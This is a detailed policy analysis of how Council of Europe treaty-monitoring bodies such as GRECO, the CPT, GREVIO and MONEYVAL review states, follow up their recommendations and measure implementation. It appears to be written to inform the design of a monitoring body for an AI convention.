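GRECO's plenary meets in Strasbourg about three times a year. The evaluation team presents its report, the government's representatives may make a statement, and then the delegations question both. If the report concerns the president's own country, someone else chairs. GRECO adopted the report on Romania on 9 June 2023, seven months after the visit. Its rules now normally limit this interval to six months.

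Jongen described the decision procedure as "consensus minus one": all the members must agree on the text except the state under review, which cannot block it. Her study, *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (2018), compared GRECO with two other peer reviews. One is the OECD Working Group on Bribery, in which mostly wealthy trading nations check whether members prosecute companies that bribe foreign officials. The other is the Implementation Review Mechanism of the UN Convention against Corruption, which covers most of the world. In 2015 Jongen surveyed the officials who take part in them and received 272 responses from a sample of 558. She also conducted 45 interviews. These are some of the average scores on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better:

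| | GRECO | OECD | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from political bias | 2.97 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Accurate picture of states' performance | 3.07 | 2.96 | 2.68 |
| Pressure from other states | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.30 |
| Public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Trust in other delegates | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.93 |

The scores measure insiders' opinions, not whether states changed their laws, and insiders may flatter a procedure they belong to. Comparing the three procedures is more informative than any single score. Trust was about the same in all three, although Jongen had expected more in the smaller groups. The UN mechanism scored lowest on pressure and accuracy, and her interviews suggest why. Its members do not discuss individual country reports in plenary. The reviewed state must agree to the text of its report and decides whether to receive a visit, and at the time nobody followed up the recommendations.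 One delegate said that countries simply read out statements at the UN meetings.

In GRECO and the OECD group, by contrast, delegates ask critical questions and request evidence of progress. A prosecutor who must explain a lack of progress since the last meeting to 47 other delegations has a reason to press colleagues at home. Delegates also told Jongen that they learned from the visits and debates and made contacts they could use later when they needed legal assistance from another country.

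Debate in plenary also promotes equal treatment. Delegates whose own countries have received a recommendation tend to insist that others in the same position receive it too. A recommendation that GRECO has issued to one state becomes a standard for later evaluations.

The same mechanism encourages bargaining. A delegate who expects a new recommendation to cause trouble at home has an interest in stopping it when it first comes up in another country's report. Jongen's interviewees described friendly states defending each other, and leniency between neighbours or states with similar legal systems. Several admitted doing this themselves. Some thought the rest of the plenary partly offset such favours. Consensus minus one does not formally prevent them, because a close ally of the reviewed state can still object.

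GRECO delegates also complained about vague standards. In the fourth round GRECO relied on non-binding texts, and delegates disagreed about what counted as good performance, which led to long discussions. The AI convention is binding but very general, so a plenary applying it would face the same difficulty from the start.

The plenary also has little time for each report. It examined at least eight follow-up reports over four days in November 2025, according to Serbia's Agency for Prevention of Corruption in *101. Plenary Meeting of the Group od States against Corruption (GRECO)* (2025). Delegates who have not read a report closely will mostly defer to the team that wrote it or to the secretariat.

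The kind of official who takes part also matters. GRECO's delegates are mostly specialists such as prosecutors, judges and anti-corruption officials. The UN meetings include many more diplomats, and interviewees said that the diplomats steered the discussion towards procedure and often lacked the knowledge to ask awkward questions. Specialists are still officials, however, and the four evaluators in Romania all worked for their own states, which GRECO would evaluate on the same theme.

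The OECD group shows how much a peer review can depend on a single member. Jongen's interviewees said that the United States prepared thoroughly, sent large delegations and put pressure on laggards. Some saw its influence as excessive, which may help explain the group's poor score for political bias, but others credited it with making the group effective. In August 2026, Bonucci and Maia Daniel wrote in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that the system had always been based on the assumption that one of its 46 parties would set the pace, and that this assumption no longer held.

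### Publication

The replies to the questionnaire stay confidential, and GRECO has traditionally published a report only with the state's consent, which most governments give. Romania's report appeared on 7 September 2023, three months after adoption. Belarus never authorised the publication of any report, according to Emerging Europe's *GRECO declares Belarus non-compliant with anti-corruption standards*, so other members of the plenary could read the findings but Belarusian citizens could not.

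In June 2024 GRECO agreed on a rule that would end governments' veto over publication. GRECO would publish every report within five months of adoption. The clause is in square brackets in the rules because it depends on an amendment to GRECO's statute, which the Statutory Committee, a separate body of member governments, must approve. Automatic publication is evidently harder to add later than to include from the start. The OECD group has routinely published all its country reports.

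### State officials compared with independent experts

The most direct comparison of peers with experts comes from the United Nations, where both review the same human rights. In the Universal Periodic Review, diplomats assess each other's countries about every four years, and each recommendation is attributed to the state that made it. The UN treaty bodies are committees of independent experts who examine governments' reports on how they apply a particular treaty. In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, Carraro (2019) surveyed participants in both systems and interviewed 40 of them.

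Most respondents thought that the Universal Periodic Review, which is conducted by diplomats, put substantial public pressure on governments, while only a little over a third thought so of the treaty bodies, which are made up of experts. Interviewees explained that a government finds it harder to refuse a recommendation from a country with which it wants good relations than to dismiss an expert's advice as academic.

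About half the respondents said that the Universal Periodic Review, which diplomats conduct, gave an accurate picture of states to a large extent or completely. A large majority said the same of the treaty bodies, which are made up of experts, and nobody thought that they failed altogether. One interviewee suggested that if the countries' names were removed from the diplomats' reviews of Finland and China, readers would not be able to tell which country respected human rights more, but that they could tell from the experts' reports.

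Diplomats' recommendations were also vaguer than the experts'. Of the 46,584 recommendations that states made in the Universal Periodic Review up to May 2016, only 34% asked for a specific action. But interviewees found many of the experts' recommendations unrealistic. About 77% of treaty body members thought the bodies' recommendations were largely or completely feasible, compared with 53% of the diplomats who received them.

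Carraro concluded that governments already willing to improve gain more from experts, who tell them exactly what is wrong, while reluctant governments respond more to their peers. Her evidence, like Jongen's, consists of participants' opinions, and a diplomat who spends weeks preparing for the Universal Periodic Review may well overestimate its effect at home.

GRECO combines expert review with peer review. Specialists visit the country and draft the report, and the whole membership adopts it, so no recommendation depends on one state's diplomatic relations. Its recommendation to Romania on donations is far more specific than most recommendations diplomats make in Geneva. The findings on the Universal Periodic Review therefore apply more to reviews by diplomats than to peer review in general.

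Two reviews of the same subject can also undermine each other. In *When Recommendations Collide*, Carraro summarised 22 more interviews, with diplomats, experts, UN staff and non-governmental organisations. Diplomats often repeat a treaty body's recommendation in softer words, and the government then carries out the softer version and treats the matter as closed. The two reviews strengthen each other mainly when the diplomats' version keeps the detail of the original and the government accepts it. Experts can also contradict one another. One UN committee told Sweden to set no time limit for prosecuting torture, and another later asked for a limit that reflected the gravity of the crime.

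### Experts, peers or a mixture

The designer of a new monitoring body has to decide who gathers the facts, who writes the report and who puts pressure on the government. Independent experts are better suited to the first two jobs. Unlike state reviewers, they can criticise a government without worrying about trade relations or a harsh review in return. If they have the CPT's powers, they can also arrive unannounced. But they still depend on governments, which elect them and may leave seats empty, and a state that ignores their report faces little embarrassment in front of other governments.

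Peer review gives governments a reason to take part because each one evaluates others as well as being evaluated. The United States belongs to GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, which suggests that this can work outside Europe. The evaluators understand how a ministry works and can draw on their experience of the same problems at home. But peer review needs enough members that can spare competent officials. GRECO can choose from a long list of prosecutors and judges, while few governments yet employ many people who have examined an AI system.

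GRECO's rules allow scientific experts to join a team of officials. This improves the draft report, but the plenary can still change it. In GRETA and GREVIO, the expert groups on trafficking and violence against women, the experts adopt and publish their own report, which governments cannot rewrite. A committee of governments that are parties to the relevant treaty may then use the report to make recommendations to the government under review.

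Judging by the evidence from the UN, this second arrangement is better because it keeps the experts' accuracy and adds the pressure they lack. Its weak point is the committee of the parties, which may do little more than forward the experts' report if governments send diplomats from their Strasbourg embassies instead of people who know the subject.

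## Follow-up after a report

Because their recommendations are not binding, the monitoring bodies check some time after each report what the government has done, and press for more if it has done too little. The pressure varies a great deal. A government that ignores ECRI, the anti-racism body, can expect brief criticism published online, while one that neglects the anti-money-laundering standards MONEYVAL applies may find foreign banks wary of its whole economy.

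| Body | How it checks | Who judges | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRECO | Written reports from the government, the first after 18 months | Two other members draft, all members adopt | Declaration of non-compliance |
| CPT | Written response from the government, talks with ministers, return visits | The CPT's own members | Public statement |
| ECRI | A check on a few priority recommendations after about two years | ECRI's own members | Published conclusions |
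| GRETA and GREVIO | Report from the government by a date that a committee of the parties sets | Representatives of the parties | Further recommendations |
| MONEYVAL | Regular progress reports from the government | All members | Referral to the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of deficient countries |

### GRECO's compliance procedure

GRECO has the most formal procedure. For the fifth evaluation round, which covers central government and law enforcement, the current rules of GRECO, dating from June 2024, lay down these steps:

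1. Within 18 months of the adoption of the evaluation report, the government sends a situation report on what it has done about each recommendation.
2. GRECO chooses two other members, whose delegates act as rapporteurs and draft a compliance report with the secretariat's help. The government has 14 days to comment on the draft.
3. The plenary debates and adopts the compliance report, normally within six months of receiving the situation report. It grades each recommendation as implemented satisfactorily (or otherwise dealt with satisfactorily), partly implemented or not implemented.
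4. Unless every recommendation has the top grade, the government sends a second situation report within another 18 months, and the rapporteurs draft a second compliance report.
5. If at least two-thirds of the recommendations now have the top grade, GRECO closes the procedure, although it may ask for more information first. If not, the government must report again within 12 months, and GRECO adopts an addendum.

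If a state uses all the time allowed, its second compliance report comes four years after the evaluation, and the addendum comes a year and a half after that. GRECO adopted Romania's evaluation report in June 2023, and Romania has until the end of December 2026 to supply its second round of information.

The two-thirds rule treats all recommendations alike, so a government can leave the hardest third undone. In exceptional cases GRECO may close a file when slightly fewer than two-thirds have been carried out. The rules require it to consider each recommendation's importance only in those cases.

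GRECO chooses rapporteurs partly because their countries neighbour the state under review or have a similar legal system. This helps them understand its laws, but Jongen's interviewees associated these ties with leniency. The rapporteurs do not repeat the country visit and work mainly from the government's account. That account is confidential, so local organisations that could contradict it usually cannot read it.

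GRECO has several ways to increase the pressure on a state that falls short. Its president can write to the head of the state's delegation, who probably already knows about the shortfall from the debate. GRECO can also ask the president of its Statutory Committee to write to the state's ambassador in Strasbourg, or ask the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to write to its foreign minister. It can ask the state to receive a high-level mission, in which GRECO's president and other senior figures urge ministers to act. GRECO scheduled missions to Türkiye for June 2025 and to Poland for November 2025.

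If none of this works, GRECO can end the procedure and publish a declaration of non-compliance, with a record of what the state did about each recommendation. It made such a declaration about Belarus, which no longer belongs to GRECO. The Statutory Committee can also issue its own public statement.

The procedure changes in the sixth round, which covers local and regional government. GRECO will adopt up to three reports on what each state has done since its evaluation, then close the file with a concluding statement whatever the result. This should take at most about six years. The rule for this round has no two-thirds threshold and does not mention letters or missions. It will stop files from staying open indefinitely, but a government willing to accept three poor reports will face little further pressure.

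### The British and Portuguese files

GRECO's 2017 evaluation of the United Kingdom covered ministers and other senior government figures, the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency, and led to 12 recommendations. GRECO followed up with two compliance reports and an addendum, which its plenary adopted in March 2025. By then the country had fully implemented eight recommendations, or two-thirds, and partly implemented three, according to the UK government (2025), and GRECO closed the file.

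The United Kingdom had five prime ministers between the evaluation and the closure. The government published the addendum only in November 2025, eight months after its adoption. According to *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports* (Wahl, 2026), a summary of the reports published since July 2025, the United Kingdom had implemented every recommendation on law enforcement, so the four unfinished ones must all concern the top of government.

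Portugal's file is older. GRECO evaluated its rules for members of parliament, judges and prosecutors in 2015, in the fourth round, and made 15 recommendations. This is how it has gone since:

- **January 2024.** Portugal had fully implemented three recommendations and partly implemented the other 12, The Portugal News (2024) reported. GRECO called this "globally unsatisfactory" and asked for a new report by the end of the year.
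- **July 2025.** Most of the recommendations were still only partly implemented. Portugal had not regulated lobbying or changed the composition of its judicial councils to protect the independence of judges. GRECO again found the result "globally unsatisfactory" and asked for another report by 31 March 2026.

GRECO's older rules, which apply to the fourth round, set no numerical threshold. GRECO decides whether a state's overall response is unsatisfactory and, if it is, can ask for one report after another.

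GRECO's fifth-round evaluation of Portugal in 2023 made 28 recommendations while the country was still following up on an earlier round. By September 2025, Portugal had partly implemented 18 of them and fully implemented none. The same ministries now have to report on both rounds, and another is coming.

Falling behind on recommendations seems to carry little stigma inside GRECO. At its early 2025 plenary, GRECO had a British president and a Portuguese vice-president, who chaired part of the meeting. Its rules do not require officeholders to come from states in good standing.

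### Why files drag on

Wahl's summary covers 22 reports published between July 2025 and mid-February 2026. GRECO closed the procedure in six of them and asked for further information in the other 16. Denmark had fully implemented two of the 14 recommendations GRECO made in 2019, partly implemented one and not implemented the other 11 to GRECO's satisfaction. GRECO expressed dissatisfaction and asked for a report by the end of June 2026. Denmark has the officials and the money to make these changes, but its ministers may see little reason to hurry because the country has one of the best reputations in the world for clean government.

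The grade "partly implemented" makes delay easier. It applies both to a government that has almost finished implementing a recommendation and to one that has only circulated a draft. Portugal has shown that a state can keep the grade for ten years with no consequence except another request for information.

Countries often carry out recommendations about the police more fully than those about ministers. The United Kingdom and Finland completed all their recommendations on law enforcement, and GRECO was more satisfied with Croatia's and Malta's police reforms than with their government reforms. A minister can order a police force to adopt a gift register, but has to persuade colleagues to accept one for themselves. Poland is an exception. GRECO saw some progress in its central government but asked for more in its police, and Poland had fully implemented only three of the 21 recommendations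 it received.

GRECO also closes files before countries have fully implemented its recommendations. Some of these decisions are easy to defend. Ireland had three of 11 recommendations only partly implemented when GRECO closed its fourth-round file in December 2025. Finland had completed 11 of 14 when its file was closed, and the other three concern integrity rules for ministers. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s anti-corruption group welcomes Finland’s progress* reported that GRECO expects Finland to finish them under an action plan for 2025–2027. Nobody will now formally check whether it does. But delegates have limited time, and keeping Finland's file open would leave less for Denmark's.

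GRECO's decision to close its file on Belgium is harder to explain. GRECO evaluated the country's parliament, judges and prosecutors in 2014, and the follow-up report published in January 2026 found slight progress and the main problems unresolved. Portugal, with a similar record in the same round, has to keep reporting. GRECO's rules list equal treatment first among the principles for dealing with states that do not comply.

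Even the deadlines can be extended. GRECO adopted its evaluation of Monaco on 21 June 2024, so a progress report was due at the end of 2025. News.mc reported that GRECO later gave Monaco until 31 May 2026 to submit it and postponed its own review to November 2026.

### ECRI, GRETA and GREVIO

ECRI checks far fewer recommendations and finishes sooner. In each country report it marks a few, usually two, as priorities. About two years later it asks the government what it has done about them and publishes short conclusions on whether each has been implemented. The government therefore knows what it must show and when, and ECRI does not have to assess 20 measures. The drawback is that ECRI does not check the other recommendations until the next country report, so the government can safely neglect them for several years.

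After GRETA or GREVIO publishes its experts' report, the committee of the parties controls the follow-up. Under Article 68 of the Istanbul Convention, which Lewik reproduces, that committee "may" recommend how the state should carry out GREVIO's conclusions and, "if necessary", set a deadline for the state to report back. The trafficking convention has the same arrangement for GRETA. The parties are supposed to send representatives of the highest possible rank in the field, which would help if they did so consistently. The EU has had a seat on GREVIO's committee since October 2023, so it already has direct experience of this procedure.

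If GREVIO receives reliable information about a situation that needs immediate attention to prevent serious violations, it can ask the state for an urgent special report without waiting for its next evaluation round.

Under the minorities convention, governments also make the final decision. The Advisory Committee writes an opinion on each state, and the Committee of Ministers then adopts a resolution with recommendations based on that opinion.

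### MONEYVAL and the cost of appearing on a list

MONEYVAL rates each member on 40 technical standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and on 11 measures of how well its system works. A state with poor ratings enters "enhanced" follow-up and must report more often. It can earn a better technical rating by showing that it has changed its law. Like GRECO, MONEYVAL can send letters and high-level missions, but it can also refer a state to the FATF.

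The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. The "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to an action plan and remain under increased monitoring. The "black list" covers the few countries against which the FATF calls on all others to apply extra checks or countermeasures. A country leaves the grey list only after it has largely completed its plan and an FATF team has visited to verify the reforms. GRECO's procedure does not include such a visit.

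The FATF's lists matter because banks use them. A bank with customers in a listed country has to ask more questions, and it may decide that the business is not worth the effort. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF standards sooner than unlisted ones, and that the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international lending. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a grey listing.

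Both findings call for caution because the FATF does not choose countries at random, and listed countries may differ from others in ways that also affect their laws or their investors. Morse measured whether countries adopted laws, not whether they convicted anyone under them. The costs also fall on people who had no part in the failure, such as exporters and families who depend on money sent from abroad.

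Even so, the contrast with GRECO is large. The FATF put Malta on the grey list in June 2021 and removed it a year later. In November 2025 GRECO found that Malta had made limited progress in the vast majority of areas that matter for government integrity, including access to information. Money probably explains only part of the difference, because the FATF had mostly asked Malta's ministers to tighten controls on companies and tax offenders, while GRECO asked them to accept controls on themselves.

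### The CPT: talks and return visits

The CPT does not grade states or count how many of its recommendations they have carried out. It does make return visits, which are not part of the work of GRECO's rapporteurs or ECRI's priority check. Its follow-up usually begins with the government's written response to the visit report. In 2025 the committee considered 20 such responses at its plenary meetings, according to its latest general report.

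If a state has not carried out earlier recommendations, the CPT's president may ask for talks with its ministers. In 2025 the CPT held six rounds of these talks outside its normal visits, with Denmark, Latvia, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece and Ireland. The talks with Bulgaria, in March, took place before its government had answered the report on a 2024 visit. The CPT wanted to explain the recommendations that would need new laws or money, so that the government's answer would be more useful.

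Governments often bring a plan to these meetings. Latvia presented measures to break the informal hierarchy among its prisoners, including the abolition of large dormitories and a new prison with 1,200 places. Greece presented a costed five-year programme to rebuild its prison system, which the prime minister's office would oversee. Prisons take years to build, and a budget is better evidence of intent than a promise. But the CPT had already held talks with Greece about prison reform in 2022 and 2023, and conditions in Greek prisons were among the subjects of a public statement in 2011. Many of the recommendations discussed with Ireland in November were also years old.

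A return visit can check whether a government has carried out its plans. When the CPT went back to Azerbaijan in December 2022, it compared police stations and prisons with what it had found in 2020. The two prisons it visited had improved in several major respects. Almost nothing had changed in police custody, where the CPT again found widespread physical ill-treatment by officers, sometimes amounting to torture. If the government had reported on its own progress, it might have described the prisons and omitted the police.

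### Public statements

The CPT's only sanction is a public statement. Under Article 10 of the torture convention, the committee may make one if a state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation", after giving the state a chance to explain itself. This takes a two-thirds majority of the members, which would have been 28 of the 42 members at the end of 2025.

The CPT made 12 public statements between 1992 and the end of 2024. The ten up to 2021 appear in the CPT's *Public statements*:

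| Year | State | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, 1996 | Türkiye | Torture in police custody |
| 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019 | Russia | Treatment of detainees in the North Caucasus, mainly Chechnya |
| 2011 | Greece | Detention of migrants, and prisons |
| 2015 | Bulgaria | Police and prisons |
| 2017 | Belgium | No guaranteed minimum service in prisons during staff strikes |
| 2021 | Bulgaria | Psychiatric hospitals and social care homes |
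| 2024 | Azerbaijan | Police ill-treatment and refusal to co-operate |
| 2024 | Russia | Refusal to arrange visits or supply information |

Only six states have received a public statement from the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), and three of them have received at least two. An expert told Arnaut, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, that a statement usually comes late, after the state has already seriously failed to improve. Arnaut therefore wanted national parliaments to act earlier, by questioning ministers about CPT reports and having the reports translated. Governments run the prisons, so their parliaments are well placed to press them.

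In July 2017 the CPT published a statement on Belgium because strikes by prison staff had left inmates without basic services. In October a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly questioned the head of the Belgian parliamentary delegation and the CPT member who had led the visit, and decided to return to the matter a year later. By then the Belgian parliament was about to discuss a bill on minimum service, which became law in 2019. Arnaut took this as evidence that political backing in the Assembly helps bring about the improvements the CPT recommends.

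The law addressed the narrow complaint that had prompted the statement, but it did not stop prison conditions from getting worse. The CPT visited again in May 2025 and published its report on 8 September 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Deteriorating prison conditions in Belgium risk exposing people to inhuman treatment* (2026), the committee found that overcrowding, violence and the provision of services had all worsened.

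**Azerbaijan** resisted more openly. The CPT's *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* (2024) gives the dates:

- **July 2023.** The CPT opened the Article 10 procedure, which it uses first to intensify talks. It informed the government by letter on 4 August.
- **January 2024.** The government agreed to receive the CPT's president in Baku on 30 and 31 January. On 26 January it cancelled without explanation, two days after the Parliamentary Assembly had refused to accept the credentials of Azerbaijan's delegation.
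- **April 2024.** The CPT proposed a new date, 11 June, and received no answer.
- **June 2024.** The CPT gave notice of a visit on 11 and 12 June. On 7 June Azerbaijan's representative in Strasbourg replied that the delegation would get no access to places of detention, no private interviews and no meetings with ministers.
- **July 2024.** The CPT made its public statement on 3 July.

Azerbaijan did not claim any of the grounds on which the convention lets a state ask for a delay. The CPT called the refusal an unprecedented violation. It also published its whole report on the 2022 visit as an annex to the statement, without the government's agreement. A state that refuses to co-operate therefore risks losing the confidentiality that comes with co-operation.

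The refusal lasted about 15 months. The CPT made a full periodic visit from 22 September to 3 October 2025 and sent its report to the government in March 2026. On 2 April its president met the interior minister and two deputy ministers in Baku, according to the CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee holds high-level talks in Azerbaijan* (2026). The statement may have helped to end the refusal, though Azerbaijan's wider relations with the Council of Europe could also explain the change. Renewed cooperation does not mean that police officers beat fewer people. In JAMnews' *Council of Europe's Committee Against Torture arrives in Baku*, a commentator asked what structural changes six visits, dozens of recommendations and public statements had brought about, and if there were none, why not.

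Türkiye also let the CPT return after a statement. The committee made a periodic visit in October 1997, ten months after its second statement, and the government allowed publication of the report in 1999.

### When a state leaves

Russia went further than Azerbaijan. The Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but the torture convention is open to non-members, so Russia remained a party with a duty to admit the CPT. The CPT had last visited in 2021.

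In February and March 2024 the CPT wrote to Russia to ask what immunities its delegations would have, what practical arrangements would be made for new visits, and about the death in custody of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. It received no constructive reply. In July it opened the Article 10 procedure and invited Russia to comment, but Russia did not answer. On 18 November the CPT issued its fifth public statement on the country, *Public statement concerning the Russian Federation* (2024). Unlike the earlier statements, it did not describe what delegations had seen in Russian cells, because there had been no new visits.

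The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that the Council of Europe had blocked the election of a new Russian member of the CPT after the previous member's term ended in December 2023. Russia did lose its seat, but the CPT visits other states with vacant seats, and the vacancy did not prevent Russia from answering letters or issuing visas.

Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from the convention on 29 September 2025, as the EU's diplomatic service noted in *Russia* (2025). Russia gave notice a month later, and the CPT did not visit the country in the year before the withdrawal took effect. By then the CPT had five times used the strongest measure the convention allows against Russia.

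## How far recommendations have been implemented

GRECO keeps the fullest record of any Council of Europe monitoring body of how governments have acted on its advice, because it grades how far each of its recommendations has been implemented. The usual summary of such a record is an implementation rate, the share of recommendations that the monitoring body considers fully carried out by a given date. Anyone who wants to copy these procedures needs to know how high the rates are, what they measure, and whether the governments would have acted anyway.

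### GRECO's totals

GRECO's *25th General Activity Report (2024)* (2025) charts the results of the fourth and fifth rounds for each state at the end of 2024, and newer totals exist for recommendations that states have not implemented at all:

| Group | Fully, end of 2024 | Partly, end of 2024 | Not, end of 2024 | Not, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 47% | 36% | 17% | 16% |
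| Judges | 62% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Prosecutors | 70% | 22% | 8% | 6% |
| Central governments | 22% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Police forces | 35% | 37% | 28% | 23% |

The figures in the last column come from a June 2026 Council of Europe announcement. The shares of fully implemented recommendations for governments and police come from Politis, a Cypriot news outlet. Politis presented them as 2025 figures, but they fit GRECO's totals for the end of 2024, so they probably date from then.

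The June announcement reported that governments had fully or partly implemented 69.6% of GRECO's recommendations on central government, up from 63% a year earlier, but it gave no figure for full implementation alone. At the end of 2024, governments had fully implemented little more than a third of the recommendations in that 63% and only partly implemented the rest.

Recommendations on members of parliament and ministers, who would have to adopt rules that bind themselves, have the lowest implementation rates in their rounds. The gap between the two rounds is partly due to states having had about five years longer to carry out the fourth-round recommendations.

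GRECO's fifth-round figures covered 26 states at the end of 2024 and 32 at the end of 2025. The rise of almost seven points for governments therefore combines progress in the first 26 states with the results of the six added in 2025.

GRECO's habit of closing files distorts the annual results in another way. Of the 17 fourth-round reports it published in 2024, only one found a state's compliance "globally unsatisfactory". In 2025 the share was 46%, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Group of States against Corruption (GRECO): released the 2025 General Activity Report*. This rise could have happened without any government's compliance getting worse, because GRECO had closed 13 of the 17 files. Most of the remaining procedures had been running for 9 to 13 years, and the states still in them were largely the ones that had done least.

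GRECO's implementation figures cover only published reports, and most governments can delay publication. In June 2025, GRECO was waiting for permission to release reports from the two previous years on Azerbaijan, Czechia, Hungary and Türkiye (GRECO, 2025). One was Hungary's first fifth-round compliance report, which is why Hungary is missing from the fifth-round charts. If governments hold back bad reports for longer than good ones, the published averages are too high.

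The fourth-round totals also count some recommendations more than once, apparently because a recommendation addressed to both judges and prosecutors counts once for each group. Romania received 13 recommendations, but GRECO's chart has 24. Bereziuk reported in *Ukraine has implemented most of the Council of Europeʼs recommendations* that Ukraine received 31, but GRECO's chart has 41. Judges and prosecutors have implemented a larger share of their recommendations than members of parliament, so the double counting probably raises the overall rate.

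GRECO itself warns readers not to use the charts to rank countries.

### Comparing states at different stages

A state's rate depends heavily on how long ago GRECO evaluated it. These are fifth-round results:

| State | Evaluated | Years to latest report | Fully | Partly | Not | Implementation rate | Rate including "partly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2024 | About 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5% | 74% |
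| Romania | 2023 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 8% | 92% |
| Serbia | 2022 | About 4 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13% | 54% |
| Greece | 2021 | About 4 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 35% | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 2017 | About 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 92% |
| Finland | 2018 | Almost 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 79% | 100% |

Romania's implementation rate depends heavily on how one counts partly implemented recommendations. Of its 26 recommendations, two were fully implemented and 22 partly implemented, according to Agerpres' *Romania has fully implemented two of 26 recommendations* (2025). The rate is 8% if only full implementation counts, 50% if each partly implemented recommendation counts as half, and 92% if they count in full. All three calculations are valid, but a government and its critics will choose different ones.

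The choice of measure can also change which of two countries ranks higher. Serbia has fully implemented a larger share of its recommendations than Romania, but it has not started on 11 of its 24, while Romania has at least started on nearly all of its own. Romania also had two fewer years to act.

First compliance reports usually show little progress. Governments have 18 months before their first progress report, which is often too little time to get a law through parliament. By the time of their first compliance reports, Italy and Serbia had completed one recommendation each, and Greece and Portugal none. Cyprus did better, and GRECO credited it with implementing 31% of the recommendations on its government and 22% of those on its police.

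The fairest comparison is between two reports on the same state, because the recommendations stay the same. Greece and Serbia were at the same stage in 2026, with a second compliance report about four years after evaluation, and had moved at very different speeds:

| State | First compliance report, 2024 | Second compliance report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 fully, 6 partly, 11 not | 6 fully, 11 partly, 0 not |
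| Serbia | 1 fully, 10 partly, 13 not | 3 fully, 10 partly, 11 not |

The Serbian news agency Beta reported in August 2026 that Serbia's law on preventing corruption still did not cover chiefs of staff and advisers, and that ministers had no code of conduct. GRECO judged that neither Serbia nor Greece was in sufficient compliance. Greece was well ahead of Serbia but had completed only about a third of the recommendations it received, and GRECO closes a file once a country has completed two-thirds.

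States can also implement many of their recommendations late. Finland had completed only four of its 14 recommendations according to a 2024 report, but 11 when GRECO closed the file less than two years later. A count at the six-year mark would have made Finland look persistently slow to comply. North Macedonia, which GRECO evaluated in 2019, had completed 13 of 23 by 2023 and 17 when its file closed.

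Other cases suggest that some recommendations are never implemented, however long GRECO waits. Ten years after its fourth-round evaluation, Romania had fully implemented eight of 13 recommendations, according to Romania Insider's *Council of Europe’s GRECO says progress made, but Romania must do more* (2026). The other five all concerned members of parliament. Denmark had completed two of the six recommendations it received in 2014. Irish Legal News' *Denmark* reported no progress on the other four, which also all concerned members of parliament. At the end of 2024, Belgium had completed ten of its 11 recommendations on judges and prosecutors but only one of its eight on members of parliament.

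### What a grade is worth

GRECO writes the recommendations, grades the responses and publishes the totals, and it has an interest in showing that its work has results. It is not an especially lenient marker. All 13 fifth-round compliance reports it published in 2024 ended with a finding that the state had not done enough. But its standard for "implemented" varies from one recommendation to the next. GRECO's *Second Compliance Report Greece* (2026) gives the reasons for each grade, and four of them show the range:

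| What GRECO had asked for | What Greece had done by March 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| An independent assessment of the rules on access to information, followed by reform | Changed the law without the assessment | Dealt with satisfactorily |
| Independent investigation of complaints against the police, and a system to track them | Strengthened the rules on investigations and planned an electronic tracking system | Implemented satisfactorily |
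| Pay for police overtime, and a shift pattern that protects officers' private lives | Introduced allowances and took steps against sudden changes to the roster | Implemented satisfactorily |
| A review of police officers' second jobs, with clear criteria and faster decisions | Cut decisions from as long as 14 months to 50 days at most, but adopted no new criteria | Partly implemented |

The change to the access law was an improvement, because people no longer have to show a "reasonable interest" in most documents. But GRECO recorded in the same passage that people still met delays, silence and refusals. GRECO also gave its top grade to a tracking system for police complaints that was not yet operating. The evidence on shift patterns included a statement from police headquarters that it had received no complaints in two years, but officers who distrust their superiors may not complain to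 them.

Officers will have noticed the shorter wait for a decision on a second job, and GRECO could measure it. GRECO still graded this change lower than the planned tracking system. That is defensible under its method, since the recommendation covered criteria as well as speed. But it means the grades measure how closely a government followed the text of a recommendation, which is only loosely related to how much has changed for the people concerned.

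It is easier to assess whether a state has passed a law than how well the law works in practice. In its report on 2024, GRECO found that virtually all its member states now require members of parliament to declare their assets, but that checks on those declarations were weak, with some oversight bodies short of staff or not yet working. A recommendation to introduce declarations would therefore count as implemented almost everywhere, even where nobody reads them.

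Every recommendation also has the same weight. In Romania's total, publishing donations to the Gendarmerie on one web page counts as much as restricting the jobs ministers can take after leaving office, which requires a law that ministers don't want. GRECO has since listed Romania's public register of donations among the good practices of 2025. A monitoring body could raise its implementation rate by making more recommendations that are easy to carry out.

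A low rate does not mean that a country is corrupt, because the rate measures how a state responds to advice on its rules. Denmark has a poor fifth-round record, and it has long relied on custom where GRECO wants written rules. Yet in 2025 it ranked as the country with the least perceived corruption in Transparency International's index, as it had for several years.

Outside groups sometimes assess implementation themselves. In *Implementation of the GRECO Recommendations*, the campaign group Transparency Serbia examined what its government had done about GRECO's fifth-round advice, with support from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It analysed separately whether the public could find out who advises the prime minister and other members of the government. A local group can check this directly, without relying on the government's account.

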